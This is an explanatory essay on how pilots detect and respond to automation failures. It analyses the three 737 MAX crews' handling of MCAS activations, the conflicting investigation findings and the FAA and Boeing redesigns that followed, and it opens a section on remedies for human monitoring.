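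Most of the 17 crews therefore do not seem to have survived by diagnosing the problem better. Some had prioritized holding the nose angle and engine power steady. In a simulation of flight 447 without the pilot's control inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its nose angle and altitude changed little. A crew that kept the wings level and otherwise did very little would have had time to think, and the probes would have cleared. The 17 events show that a crew can fail to diagnose a problem and still land safely, but they are not a complete count of such failures, so they cannot be used to calculate a survival rate.

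Crews have also handled much greater damage. On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 that had just left Singapore with 469 people on board. Debris cut wiring and damaged the fuel and hydraulic systems, which triggered many ECAM messages. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the crew took about 50 minutes to work through the initial procedures. They landed nearly two hours after the failure, and nobody was injured.

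The Qantas crew had fifty minutes, while the Air France crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the continuous stall warning on flight 447. The A380 remained controllable, its crew could hold it in a steady pattern near the airport, and five pilots happened to be in the cockpit to share the work. Judged by the number of messages alone, the Qantas crew would have seemed to be in greater danger.

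The crew of US Airways flight 1549 had little time, but their problem was easy to diagnose. In January 2009 their plane struck a flock of geese after leaving New York and lost nearly all thrust from both engines. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed it on the Hudson River, and all 155 people aboard survived. The crew had seen the birds, and the loss of thrust left little doubt about what had happened. They still had trouble with the checklist, which was written for a failure at high altitude and was too long for them to finish.

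| Flight | Time available | How clear the problem was | State of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning | Messages listed consequences but not the cause | Undamaged, but climbing and losing speed |
| Qantas 32 | Nearly two hours before landing | Engine failure obvious, other damage hard to assess | Badly damaged but steady |
| US Airways 1549 | About three and a half minutes before landing | Obvious | Almost no thrust, but controllable |

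These flights are famous rather than representative, and their crews also differed in skill, training and luck. Still, evidence from routine flying is consistent with the same conclusion. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise* reports that surprises are common in aviation but often have no consequences. A surprised crew usually has time to recover, or has a problem that does not get worse while they think about it.

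A safe first action that works for many failures can therefore give the crew time to diagnose the problem, as Bainbridge suggested. Holding a known nose angle and engine power would have given the crew of flight 447 that time. Holding an aircraft steady is much harder when the failure keeps moving the controls, as it did on the 737 MAX.

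## What the three 737 MAX crews faced and did

Between October 2018 and March 2019, three crews flew a 737 MAX whose left angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the nose, gave a false reading. Lion Air flight 43 landed safely in Jakarta on 28 October. The same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea the next morning as Lion Air flight 610, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Most of the detail comes from the final reports by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019) and Ethiopia's accident investigators (EAIB, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, 2022).

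On all three flights, the false reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was high. MCAS did this by moving the stabilizer, the horizontal surface of the tail, and it did so repeatedly whenever the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off. Pilots move the stabilizer too, which they call trimming, to reduce the force they have to hold on the control column. They could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switch on the control wheel, but it resumed about five seconds after they released the switch. Two cutout switches kept it from resuming by disconnecting the electric trim, but the pilots then had to move the stabilizer with a hand wheel. The 737 had a checklist for a runaway stabilizer, meaning one that moves without a command from the pilots, and it ended with those switches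 and the hand wheel.

Pilots read the stabilizer's position on a scale from 0 units (fully nose down) to 17 (fully nose up). The Lion Air aircraft was set at 6.6 units before its last flight and the Ethiopian one at 5.6.

### The sensor that read 21 degrees too high

Three days before the crash, the speed and altitude readings began to vanish from the captain's display on the Lion Air aircraft, which had flown fewer than 900 hours. Engineers in Manado and Denpasar ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and cleared fault messages, but the fault kept coming back. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. Investigators later found that the old sensor did have a wiring fault, which stopped it working properly below about 60°C.

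The replacement was a used sensor that Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company, had repaired in 2017. It read 21 degrees too high. The engineer did not have the recommended test equipment, but the manual allowed him to test the sensor without it by moving the vane fully up, to the centre and fully down, and checking the reading on a computer each time. He did not write the readings down. Investigators later received photographs that supposedly documented the work, but the clock in one showed a time before the replacement had arrived, and others were of a different aircraft.

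When the old sensor failed, the computers rejected its signal and blanked the captain's readings, which made the fault visible. The new sensor sent a wrong value that the computers accepted. An alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors would have pointed to this fault, but KNKT found that the alert was not available on this aircraft.

### How Lion Air 43 survived

Flight 43 left Denpasar for Jakarta at about 22:20 local time. The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran for the whole flight. The crew also got warnings that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Another light indicated a pressure difference in the system that makes the column feel heavier at speed.

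The captain compared the two main displays, decided that his was wrong and gave control to the first officer. A check against the standby instrument confirmed that the captain's display was wrong. He called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed and then looked down to get the checklist. At that moment a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told him that the aircraft was diving. The captain told the first officer to pull up. The first officer replied that the column was heavy, and the captain told him to trim.

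The captain then made an urgency call, reporting an instrument failure. He noticed that the stabilizer moved nose down by itself a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. After the third time, the first officer said that the column was too heavy to hold. The captain decided that this was a runaway stabilizer and used the cutout switches, about eight minutes after take-off and two minutes and 22 seconds after the urgency call. The aircraft had begun to dive before the call, so more than two minutes and 22 seconds had passed since the first activation.

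A few minutes later he switched the electric trim back on, and the nose-down movements resumed almost at once. Whatever his reason for trying this, the result was good evidence that he had the right checklist. He switched the trim off again, and the crew trimmed by hand wheel for the rest of the flight.

In KNKT's account, the third pilot warned of the dive and the captain made the diagnosis, although early press reports credited the third pilot with the solution. His warning was valuable because the captain was looking down at the time. The cockpit voice recorder kept only about two hours of sound, so the recording of flight 43 was gone by the time of the crash. Investigators had to rely on flight data and the crew's memories, so the third pilot may have contributed more than the written accounts show.

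The captain's early decision to hand over control probably mattered at least as much. The pilot with working instruments was then flying, and the captain was free to watch the trim. He still did not know what was moving it. In his report to the airline, he blamed the speed trim system, an older function that also moves the stabilizer automatically, and thought the disagreement between the speed readings had made it run the wrong way. He did not need to know the cause, because the runaway stabilizer procedure works whatever is moving the stabilizer, as long as the crew recognise that it is running away.

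### What the next crew did not know

The crew flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker running. None of the checklists they had used told them to land at the nearest suitable airport. Most crews have been more cautious: of 30 flights with an active stick shaker in Boeing's records from 2001 to 2018, 24 returned or diverted and only five carried on, including this one. (The records do not show what the other crew did.)

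After landing, the captain wrote up the speed and altitude disagreements and the pressure light. He did not mention the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of the other faults, or the use of the cutout switches. Engineers in Jakarta therefore flushed the air-pressure lines and cleaned an electrical connector. Their tests passed, and they released the aircraft at 02:30.

The captain also filed a safety report that mentioned the trim running the wrong way. The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 08:30, two hours after the aircraft crashed.

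Losing this information removed the best chance of preventing the accident. A note that the stabilizer had run away and that the cutout switches had stopped it would have given the next crew the diagnosis before takeoff. The voice recorder did not capture that crew discussing the previous flight's problems.

### Lion Air 610: twenty-one activations, then five

The captain of flight 610 was 31 and had flu. The first officer, 41, had not been due to fly and got a call at four in the morning. Both had thousands of hours on the 737.

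The stick shaker started as the nose lifted. Within 40 seconds the crew also had a brief warning that the aircraft was wrongly configured for take-off, a brake warning light and the two disagreement alerts. The first officer asked whether the captain wanted to return, and got no answer. The captain kept flying the aircraft, although his instruments were the faulty ones.

When the flaps finished retracting, just under two minutes after the aircraft left the ground, the automatic trim ran nose down for ten seconds and moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed the nose back up and asked for the flaps to be extended again. Extending them shut off MCAS, though neither pilot could have known it, because their manuals did not cover MCAS. For more than two and a half minutes, the automatic trim made only smaller movements. Then the flaps were retracted again, with no discussion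 on the recording, and MCAS resumed.

Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times, about once every 16 seconds. Each time, the captain countered it with nose-up trim, usually enough to bring the stabilizer back above 5 units, and he kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Pilots trim constantly when they fly by hand, and the 737's stabilizer also moves by itself in normal flight, so he may have corrected each movement without recognizing that together they were signs of a failure. The published transcript does not show him mentioning the trim to the first officer.

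About a minute after take-off, the captain asked for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer took another three minutes and 40 seconds to find the checklist and start reading, and he was busy with it almost until the end of the flight. The checklist was reasonable for the alerts they had, but it was for finding a speed they could trust, and the stabilizer was the greater danger. Meanwhile, air traffic controllers gave the crew seven new headings in about five minutes. The crew had reported a flight control problem, but not how serious it was.

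Sixty-six seconds before the recording ended, the captain asked the first officer to take over for a while. The next table adds up the trim movements in KNKT's timeline, to the nearest few seconds.

| | Captain flying, after the flaps came in again | First officer flying |
|---|---|---|
| Length of period | 5 min 20 s | 1 min |
| MCAS activations | 21 | 5 |
| Total nose-down trim by MCAS | about 95 s | about 25 s |
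| Total nose-up trim by the crew | about 120 s | about 10 s |
| Last recorded stabilizer position | 4.8 units | 0.3 units |

The first officer trimmed for three seconds as he took over, which put the stabilizer at 5.4 units. After that his inputs mostly lasted only one or two seconds, and each MCAS cycle left the aircraft trimmed further nose-down. The force of his pull on the column rose from 65 pounds to 82 and then to 93. He said twice that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was arranging an altitude with the controller, replied that it was OK.

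Keeping the plane flying depended on the captain repeating a correction that he had not explained to anybody, and this lasted only until he let go of the controls. He might have been able to carry on until they landed, and extending the flaps to land would have stopped MCAS anyway.

### Ethiopian 302: the right switches, too soon

The Ethiopian captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. His first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. The plane's left angle-of-attack sensor worked normally during the take-off run, but just after lift-off its reading jumped, reaching 74.5 degrees. The right sensor never showed more than 15.3 degrees, and the largest gap between the two was 59 degrees. The recording ended exactly five minutes after the readings began to diverge.

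| Time after the sensor failed | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The captain's stick shaker starts, and his speed and altitude begin to read too low |
| 4 s | The master caution and anti-ice lights come on |
| 12 and 17 s | The captain tries to engage the autopilot, which refuses both times |
| 39 s | The autopilot engages |
| 61 s | The captain calls for the flaps to come in |
| 72 s | The autopilot disconnects by itself |
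| 76 s | First MCAS activation, nine seconds, leaving the stabilizer at 2.1 units |
| 90 s | The captain trims up for two seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 98 s | Second activation, which the captain interrupts by trimming up for nine seconds |
| 114 s | The crew use the cutout switches, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units |
| 119 s | Third activation, which has no effect because the power is off |
| 157 s | The overspeed warning starts and does not stop |
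| 183 to 192 s | The first officer tries the hand wheel and says that it is not working |
| 267 s | The crew have restored power, and make two short nose-up trim inputs |
| 277 s | Fourth activation, five seconds, taking the stabilizer from 2.3 units to 1.0 |
| 300 s | The recording ends |

The Ethiopian Airlines crew reached the cutout switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, far sooner than the crew of Lion Air flight 43. The first officer, who had 361 flight hours, suggested using them. In principle, the crew had heard about the danger from a US emergency directive issued after the Lion Air crash.

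But cutting the power froze the stabilizer where it was. It had been at 4.6 units before MCAS started and was now at 2.3, so the pilots had to keep pulling to hold the nose up. The figures in EAIB's timeline allow a rough estimate of how much more electric trim they needed. The last activation moved the stabilizer 1.3 units in five seconds, or 0.26 units a second. At that rate the second one, which lasted about seven seconds, moved it about 1.8 units, and nine seconds of the captain's trimming undid this. His switch therefore moved the stabilizer about 0.2 units a second. Getting back to 4.6 units would have taken

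(4.6 − 2.3) ÷ 0.2 = 11.5 seconds.

Holding the switch for about twelve seconds longer before the cutout would have removed most of the load on the column. The captain let go when the ground-proximity alerts stopped, which must have looked like the end of the immediate danger.

The aircraft's high speed made the crew's task harder. The autothrottle normally reduces power after take-off, but the left and right airspeed readings disagreed so much that it stopped receiving valid commands and left the engines at about their take-off setting. The crew got no explicit alert, only a display that still read "ARM" when it would normally have changed to "N1". They had selected 238 knots but were flying at 332 when they turned off the electric trim with the cutout switches, and at 367 when they turned it back on.

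The force of the air on the tail grows with the square of the speed, so compared with 238 knots it was greater by a factor of

(332 ÷ 238)² = 1.9 at the cutout, and

(367 ÷ 238)² = 2.4 when power returned.

That force also makes it harder to turn the hand wheel, which moves the stabilizer through cables and a screw. Pulling back on the column adds to the load on the screw by raising the elevator, the hinged rear part of the tail. Pilots can ease the load by letting the column go forward for a moment, but the nose then drops, and few people would choose that while pulling out of a dive near the ground.

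The captain also needed the first officer's help to pull back the control column. They pulled with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg) for two and a half minutes, and EAIB found that the nose rose when both pilots pulled and fell when only one did. To turn the trim wheel, the first officer had to stop pulling.

Nobody can be sure why the pilots did not reduce thrust. Both called out the speed, but the captain's stick shaker indicated an imminent stall while the overspeed warning indicated that the aircraft was flying too fast, and his own airspeed display read about 20 knots low. Reducing thrust also tends to lower the nose of an aircraft with engines mounted under its wings.

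After more than two minutes of this, the captain said that their pull was not enough and then "put them up". The recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. Restoring the power gave the crew back the electric trim, which could still move the stabilizer, but it also allowed MCAS to move it again. The crew made two trim inputs, which were too short to make a measurable difference. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS ran again. The pitch went from slightly nose up to almost eight degrees nose down in three and a half seconds, and the crew could not stop the dive.

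### Who was to blame, and for what

KNKT listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610 rather than one probable cause. The first was that the people who designed and certified the aircraft made wrong assumptions about how pilots respond to malfunctions. Partly because of those assumptions, they accepted an MCAS that relied on one sensor, which left it vulnerable to a single bad reading. Pilots' manuals and training did not cover MCAS, and the alert for disagreeing angle-of-attack sensors did not work. Xtra Aerospace had miscalibrated the replacement sensor, and investigators could not establish that the engineer in Denpasar had tested it properly. The crew of flight 43 did not log the stick shaker or their use of the runaway stabilizer procedure.

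The ninth factor is that the crew of flight 610 did not effectively manage the alerts, repeated activations and radio calls. Weaknesses that instructors had noted in training came back during the flight. The first officer's records list trouble with hand flying, stall recovery and situational awareness, and an assessor had told the captain to work on crew coordination.

Readers could emphasize different findings from such a list. Jeffrey Guzzetti, who used to run accident investigation at the US Federal Aviation Administration, told the Los Angeles Times that it confirmed Boeing's failure to ensure a safe design and the regulator's failure to catch it. The article's headline, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), also cited the pilots' failures.

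The Ethiopian report of December 2022 was much narrower. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces its probable cause, which begins with "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", describes the activation as unrecoverable and does not mention the crew.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) objected to the Ethiopian bureau's final report and published its comments itself because the bureau had left them out. It agreed that MCAS had caused the nose-down movements, but not that these alone made the aircraft unrecoverable. It thought a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered. It wanted the probable cause to include the pilots' inadequate use of electric trim and their management of thrust, and the contributing factors to include the airline's failure to prepare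 its crews.

France's BEA, which had read out the flight recorders, published its own objections in *Safety investigation into the accident to the Boeing 737 registered ET-AVJ* (2023). It said that the crew had not carried out the stall recovery or unreliable airspeed procedures after take-off, and that the captain had kept trying to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was running. Like the American investigators, it also criticised the crew for trimming too little and not reducing thrust.

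The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. EAIB argued that a bird strike could not explain any of the flight control and electrical faults that had started 18 days after the aircraft was delivered. The NTSB (2023) maintained that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane. The near-instant jump in the reading fits a broken vane well, as does the anti-ice warning four seconds later, which the crew traced to the left vane. Earlier electrical faults elsewhere on the aircraft are weaker evidence about the cause. The pilots faced the same false reading either way.

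Each of these agencies came from a country with an interest in the findings. The American board represented the country that built the aircraft, and the Ethiopian government owns the airline. The French objections are harder to attribute to national loyalty, because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main rival.

The American and French criticisms are mostly right about the facts of the flight. The stabilizer was at 2.3 units when the crew cut power to the electric trim, and the engines stayed near take-off thrust. About twelve more seconds of nose-up trim, or a large reduction in thrust early on, would probably have made the aircraft flyable. "Unrecoverable" is too strong for the flight as a whole, though it may be fair for the last twenty seconds.

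Even if a crew could have recovered, it doesn't follow that engineers should have counted on it. One of the three crews succeeded, but needed more than two minutes and a timely warning from a passenger in the cockpit. Another never identified the runaway stabilizer. The third identified it quickly but carried out the procedure in a way that left the aircraft barely controllable. Three flights are too few to reliably estimate a success rate. One success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%, but that range is enough to rule out the assumption that nearly every crew would cope.

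### Which step failed

| Flight | Noticing | Diagnosing | Deciding | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 43 | Immediate for the alerts; the third pilot pointed out the dive | Runaway stabilizer, after three movements that the captain noticed | Cut the power to the trim | Worked, with the hand wheel |
| Lion Air 610 | Immediate | Unreliable airspeed; nobody identified the runaway stabilizer | Counter each movement and read the airspeed checklist | Worked for over five minutes, then failed after the handover |
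| Ethiopian 302 | Immediate | Runaway stabilizer, within 38 seconds of the first activation | Cut the power before trimming fully; leave the thrust high | Hand wheel would not move; restoring power brought MCAS back |

The Lion Air 610 crew's response broke down at diagnosis, and the Ethiopian 302 crew's at decision and action. None of these flights was a case of vigilance decrement. The pilots were at the controls just after take-off, not watching a quiet display for a rare signal. The stick shaker started as they left the ground, and each crew was talking about the trouble within seconds.

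The crews did miss things, because they had too much to attend to. The Ethiopian crew do not seem to have noticed that the autothrottle had stopped managing the engines, and the first officer of Lion Air 610 read a checklist while the trim wheel beside him turned each time the stabilizer moved.

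## What regulators and Boeing changed after each crash

Nine days after Lion Air 610 crashed, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gave airlines three days to add new instructions to the 737 MAX flight manual. Boeing had issued a bulletin on the same problem a day earlier, according to AIN's *Emergency AD Addresses Faulty Sensors in Boeing 737 Max* (2018). Neither document changed the aircraft, so one false angle-of-attack reading could still set off MCAS, and pilots still had to stop it.

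The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2018) lists nine possible effects of a false reading, such as a stick shaker on one side, disagreeing speed displays and an autopilot that will not engage. A crew that saw any of them along with uncommanded trim had to follow the existing runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the electric trim off for the rest of the flight. The list made diagnosis easier because it tied a confusing set of alerts to one checklist. However, the FAA mentioned only a computer command that improves handling and could trim the nose down for up to 10 seconds at a time, without naming MCAS.

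The directive was less helpful about how to carry out the procedure. The first step was to control the aircraft with the column and the electric trim "as required". The FAA mentioned only at the end of a long note that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the load on the column before cutting power to the trim motor. The Ethiopian crew later cut that power before fully trimming the aircraft.

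Another step required pilots to use the cutout switches if relaxing the column made the trim move. This suited older 737s better than the MAX. On older models, pulling the column back interrupts nose-down trim, so a runaway may resume only when the pilot relaxes that pull. MCAS bypassed this feature while it was running, as the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) explains, so the stabilizer kept moving however hard the pilot pulled.

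### The risk the FAA accepted that winter

The FAA called the directive an interim measure. It then completed a fuller estimate of the danger using the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which it applies when a safety problem appears in airliners already in service. The FAA estimated that an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years if nobody fixed the problem, according to Marco News's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The agency must issue at least a directive when the result is above 0.02, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, and the MAX figure was 770 times that threshold.

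Peter DeFazio, who chaired the US House transportation committee, told a hearing in December 2019 that the FAA had concluded 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and respond correctly within 10 seconds, amid all the alarms (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019). When the FAA made that estimate, two crews had faced the failure, and one of them had coped, after more than two minutes.

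A simplified calculation shows how much depends on such an assumption:

accidents = sensor failures × share of crews who fail to cope.

If 1% of crews fail to cope, 15.4 accidents imply 1,540 sensor failures over the life of the fleet. That many sensor failures would cause 154 accidents if 10% of crews failed to cope.

The statistician Arnold Barnett thought the FAA had greatly underestimated the risk. Grams Luftfartsblogg (2019), an aviation blog, reproduces his argument. An average of about 200 MAXs had been in service over two years, and there had been two fatal crashes, or one a year. A fleet of 4,800 is 24 times as large, so at the same rate per aircraft it would have 24 crashes a year, whereas the FAA's estimate works out at one every three years.

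At the crash rate the FAA estimated, 200 aircraft flying for two years should have had about 0.03 crashes, and the chance of two or more would have been about 1 in 2,500. Two crashes are a small sample, and the FAA knew of only one when it made its estimate. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's.

The estimate matters because the FAA let the MAX keep flying. According to the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'*, the agency believed that warning pilots would give Boeing time to fix the software. If 350 aircraft flew during the four months between the directive and the second crash, the chance of a crash in that time was about 0.8% at the FAA's rate, even if the directive had no effect. At Barnett's rate, it was about 44%, or 25% without counting the Ethiopian crash. A regulator might accept a 0.8% risk for a few months, but would be unlikely to accept either of the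 higher ones.

An FAA representative said that these analyses often overstate the danger. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". His criticism applies particularly to the figure for the share of pilots who will cope, which can look precise even if nobody has measured it.

### The redesign, and what it took away from pilots

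The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, and approved its return on 18 November 2020. In its review of the redesign, the FAA (2020) set a new requirement that safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system. In its original safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly.

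| Change | How it works | Effect on the pilots' task |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of both sensors | If the two angle-of-attack readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers disable MCAS for the rest of the flight | Removes all four steps in dealing with MCAS after a failure like those in the crashes |
| One activation per event | Releasing the trim switch no longer restarts MCAS, which can act again only after the angle of attack has fallen | Removes the need to stop a series of activations |
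| Limited authority | MCAS stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose with the column alone | Removes the short deadline for diagnosing and acting |
| Cross-check between flight control computers | The computers detect and stop a wrong trim command | Removes the need to catch another, much rarer kind of runaway |
| Angle-of-attack disagree alert | The alert appears on both pilots' displays if the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds | Makes diagnosis easier |
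| Eight new or revised checklists | They cover runaway trim and the effects of a failed sensor | Makes diagnosing, deciding and acting easier |
| Ground and simulator training | Pilots practise in a full flight simulator and learn how the automatic trim works | Makes diagnosing and acting easier |

The first change would probably have prevented both crashes, because in each one the sensors disagreed by far more than 5.5 degrees. The next two protect against both sensors going wrong in the same way, which pilots and software cannot detect by comparing them. MCAS may still push the nose down once in that case, but the pilot can hold it up with the column without knowing the cause.

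The cross-check came from a wider review of the trim system. Boeing and the FAA found an extremely unlikely computer fault that also required a timely response from pilots. They could have relied on pilots to handle it with the runaway stabilizer procedure, but chose to have the computers stop it.

The angle-of-attack disagree alert does less than the other software changes because it helps only with diagnosis. Boeing had meant it to be standard on the MAX but had mistakenly linked it to an optional display. The alert has a higher threshold than the MCAS shutdown. If the two sensors differed by a steady 7 degrees, the computers would disable MCAS and turn on a light for the failed trim system, but the pilots would not get the disagree alert.

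The redesign kept the hand wheel, which the Ethiopian first officer had been unable to turn. Several pilots' unions questioned whether all pilots would be strong enough to use it. The FAA measured the strength of men and women of various sizes and flew the aircraft with the stabilizer further out of position than any failure of the new MCAS could leave it. The agency concluded that turning the wheel did not require exceptional strength. The revised procedure for a runaway stabilizer also includes steps to limit the force needed.

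Regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the checklists and training with airline pilots of varied experience. The tests led to small corrections to the unreliable airspeed checklist. Pilots in a test presumably expect something to fail, and the experiment by Casner and colleagues suggests that they would do worse when surprised. The redesign is less vulnerable to that problem than the 2018 directive was, because a slow or mistaken response to MCAS should no longer be fatal.

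### What pilots still had to sort out

Even with MCAS disabled, a sensor that reads too high can set off the stick shaker and make the speed and altitude displays disagree. Many of the roughly 230 submissions on the FAA's proposed directive concerned these problems.

The British Airline Pilots Association and families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims were among those who wanted a third angle-of-attack value. With two sensors, a computer can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. The FAA replied that MCAS did not need to keep working after a failure, since the aircraft could fly and land safely without it. That is a good answer about MCAS, but when the sensors disagree, the crew must still work out which pilot's displays to trust.

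Pilots' unions and Ethiopian Airlines also asked for a way to silence a false stick shaker, for example by pulling its circuit breaker. The FAA agreed that the shaking could be distracting but refused, saying that the breakers were hard for some pilots to reach from their seats, that a pilot might pull the wrong one, and that the unreliable airspeed checklist was already long. Canada's regulator disagreed and required Boeing to add a switch, according to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026).

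The FAA rejected a proposal to merge the unreliable airspeed and runaway stabilizer checklists, because each also had to work for other failures. It argued that with the new MCAS, the order in which crews used the two checklists was no longer critical.

### The NTSB's seven recommendations

The redesign dealt with one system on one type of aircraft. In September 2019, the NTSB had asked the FAA to re-examine, across US-certified airliners, the assumption behind the original design that pilots will respond quickly and correctly to a failure (NTSB, 2019).

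| Number | What the NTSB asked the FAA to do |
|---|---|
| A-19-10 | Make Boeing reconsider its 737 MAX safety assessments, allowing for the effect of every alert on the pilots' response, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary |
| A-19-11 | Require the same for all other US-certified airliners |
| A-19-12 | Tell foreign regulators about A-19-11 and encourage them to consider it |
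| A-19-13 | Develop sound ways to test assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures |
| A-19-14 | Write those methods into certification rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits |
| A-19-15 | Develop standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first |
| A-19-16 | Require such tools on airliners |

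The clearest progress is on the first. In its 2020 comments on the FAA's proposed redesign, the NTSB saw "positive progress" towards what it had asked for on the MAX. When the FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7, the smallest version, on 3 August 2026, it said that changes to the flight control software and crew alerts addressed NTSB recommendations and a 2020 law.

Progress on the wider recommendations is less clear. In August 2024 the FAA issued a general rule on system safety assessments, but it mainly covered hidden faults that become dangerous only when something else fails, rather than how pilots respond. A-19-13 and A-19-14 are arguably the most important of the seven recommendations, because they would replace assumptions about pilots with tests. Such tests should produce the kind of number given by the 99-in-100 figure from the winter of 2018.

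### The fight over the MAX 7 and MAX 10

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, requiring manufacturers to document their safety assessments and human-factors evaluations more fully. The Act also requires new airliner designs to have a crew alerting system that separates warnings from less urgent messages and helps pilots decide what to deal with first. This alerting requirement is close to NTSB recommendations A-19-15 and A-19-16, but it applies only to new approvals.

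The 737's alerting system did not meet the new standard. Boeing had until 27 December 2022 to get the MAX 7 and MAX 10 certified without meeting it, and was going to miss that deadline. It asked Congress for an exemption, arguing that pilots who fly several versions of the 737 are safer with the same cockpit in all of them. Relatives of people killed in the crashes objected that Boeing would escape a safety rule written because of those crashes.

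Boeing's argument has some merit, because a pilot who learns to rely on one alerting system may look for a message that the next aircraft does not have. But the same argument would justify keeping an old cockpit for as long as a manufacturer sells new versions of the aircraft.

In December 2022, Congress limited the alerting requirement to designs whose makers applied for certification on or after 27 December 2020, which excludes every version of the MAX. In return, all MAXs must have an improved angle-of-attack system and a way to shut off stall and overspeed warnings, or equivalent changes. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) explains that the deadlines for these changes run from the approval of the MAX 10.

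That approval came on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). So from October 2027 the FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate for a MAX whose design lacks the changes, and from October 2029 nobody may operate a MAX without them. Boeing must pay for the changes.

The compromise gives pilots less help than the original rule would have, but on many more aircraft. A full alerting system on the MAX 7 and MAX 10 would not have helped pilots of the MAX 8 and MAX 9. By the end of September 2026, Boeing had delivered nearly 2,500 MAXs and had orders for almost 5,000 more, so airlines will probably fly 737s without the modern alerting system for decades.

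Boeing calls the MAX 10 the first airliner certified to the full extent of the 2020 Act, but this is true only of the Act as Congress amended it.

The improved angle-of-attack system partly serves as the third source of angle-of-attack data that the FAA had considered unnecessary in 2020. Five software monitors check whether each sensor is behaving as it should. For example, the reading should fall to near zero once the aircraft has gained enough speed after take-off. If a bird hits the vane, the reading may jump and the current to the vane's heater may stop. When a monitor detects a fault, the software blocks the reading or substitutes a default value, and the pilots receive an alert identifying whether the left or right sensor has failed.

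The Lion Air sensor should have failed the near-zero check, and the Ethiopian sensor behaved in the way the bird-strike monitor is designed to detect. Blocking the false reading should also prevent many of the misleading alerts, so the crew would have much less to diagnose than under the 2020 redesign.

Boeing's engineers searched several million 737 flight records for angle-of-attack sensor failures and say the monitors would have caught every one. This is encouraging, but Boeing ran the test itself, on past failures, some of which its engineers knew about when they designed the monitors. Airlines will also need to know the false-alarm rate, which this result doesn't include, because pilots would learn to distrust the alert if the monitors often rejected healthy sensors.

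The switch for the stick shaker is harder to judge. It would have spared all three MAX crews a loud distraction, but a pilot who uses it must be sure that the stall warning is false. On Air France 447 the warning was real, and the crew did not act on it. The new sensor alert should help pilots tell a false warning from a real one. However, Boeing's engineers describe the switch as a backup for faults that the monitors don't detect, and the alert would not appear in those cases.

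## What improves human monitoring, and by how much

Boeing and the FAA made the 737 MAX safer mainly by asking less of its pilots. Where people still have to watch a machine, employers and designers can try to improve their monitoring. Most of the remedies researchers have tested help people notice a failure, but few help them work out what has failed.

| Remedy | Step it mainly helps | Where researchers have shown a benefit |
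|---|---|---|
| Rest breaks | Noticing | Laboratory |
| Feedback and planted targets | Noticing | Laboratory; airports use planted targets, but the effect on real threats is hard to measure |
| Brief return to manual control | Noticing | Laboratory flight simulation |
| Seeing the automation fail in training | Diagnosing, because people check the aid's advice | Laboratory process simulation |
| Alarms that state how likely a fault is | Noticing, and choosing what to check first | Laboratory |
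| Second monitor | Noticing | Laboratory, with mixed results |
| Cameras that detect drowsiness or distraction | Noticing | On the road, for drowsy truck drivers |

### Breaks and interruptions

A half-hour break restored detection in Mackworth's clock experiments. According to *The vigilance decrement*, telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. That last claim is hard to reconcile with Shalev's account, in which a telephone message urging people to try harder raised detection.

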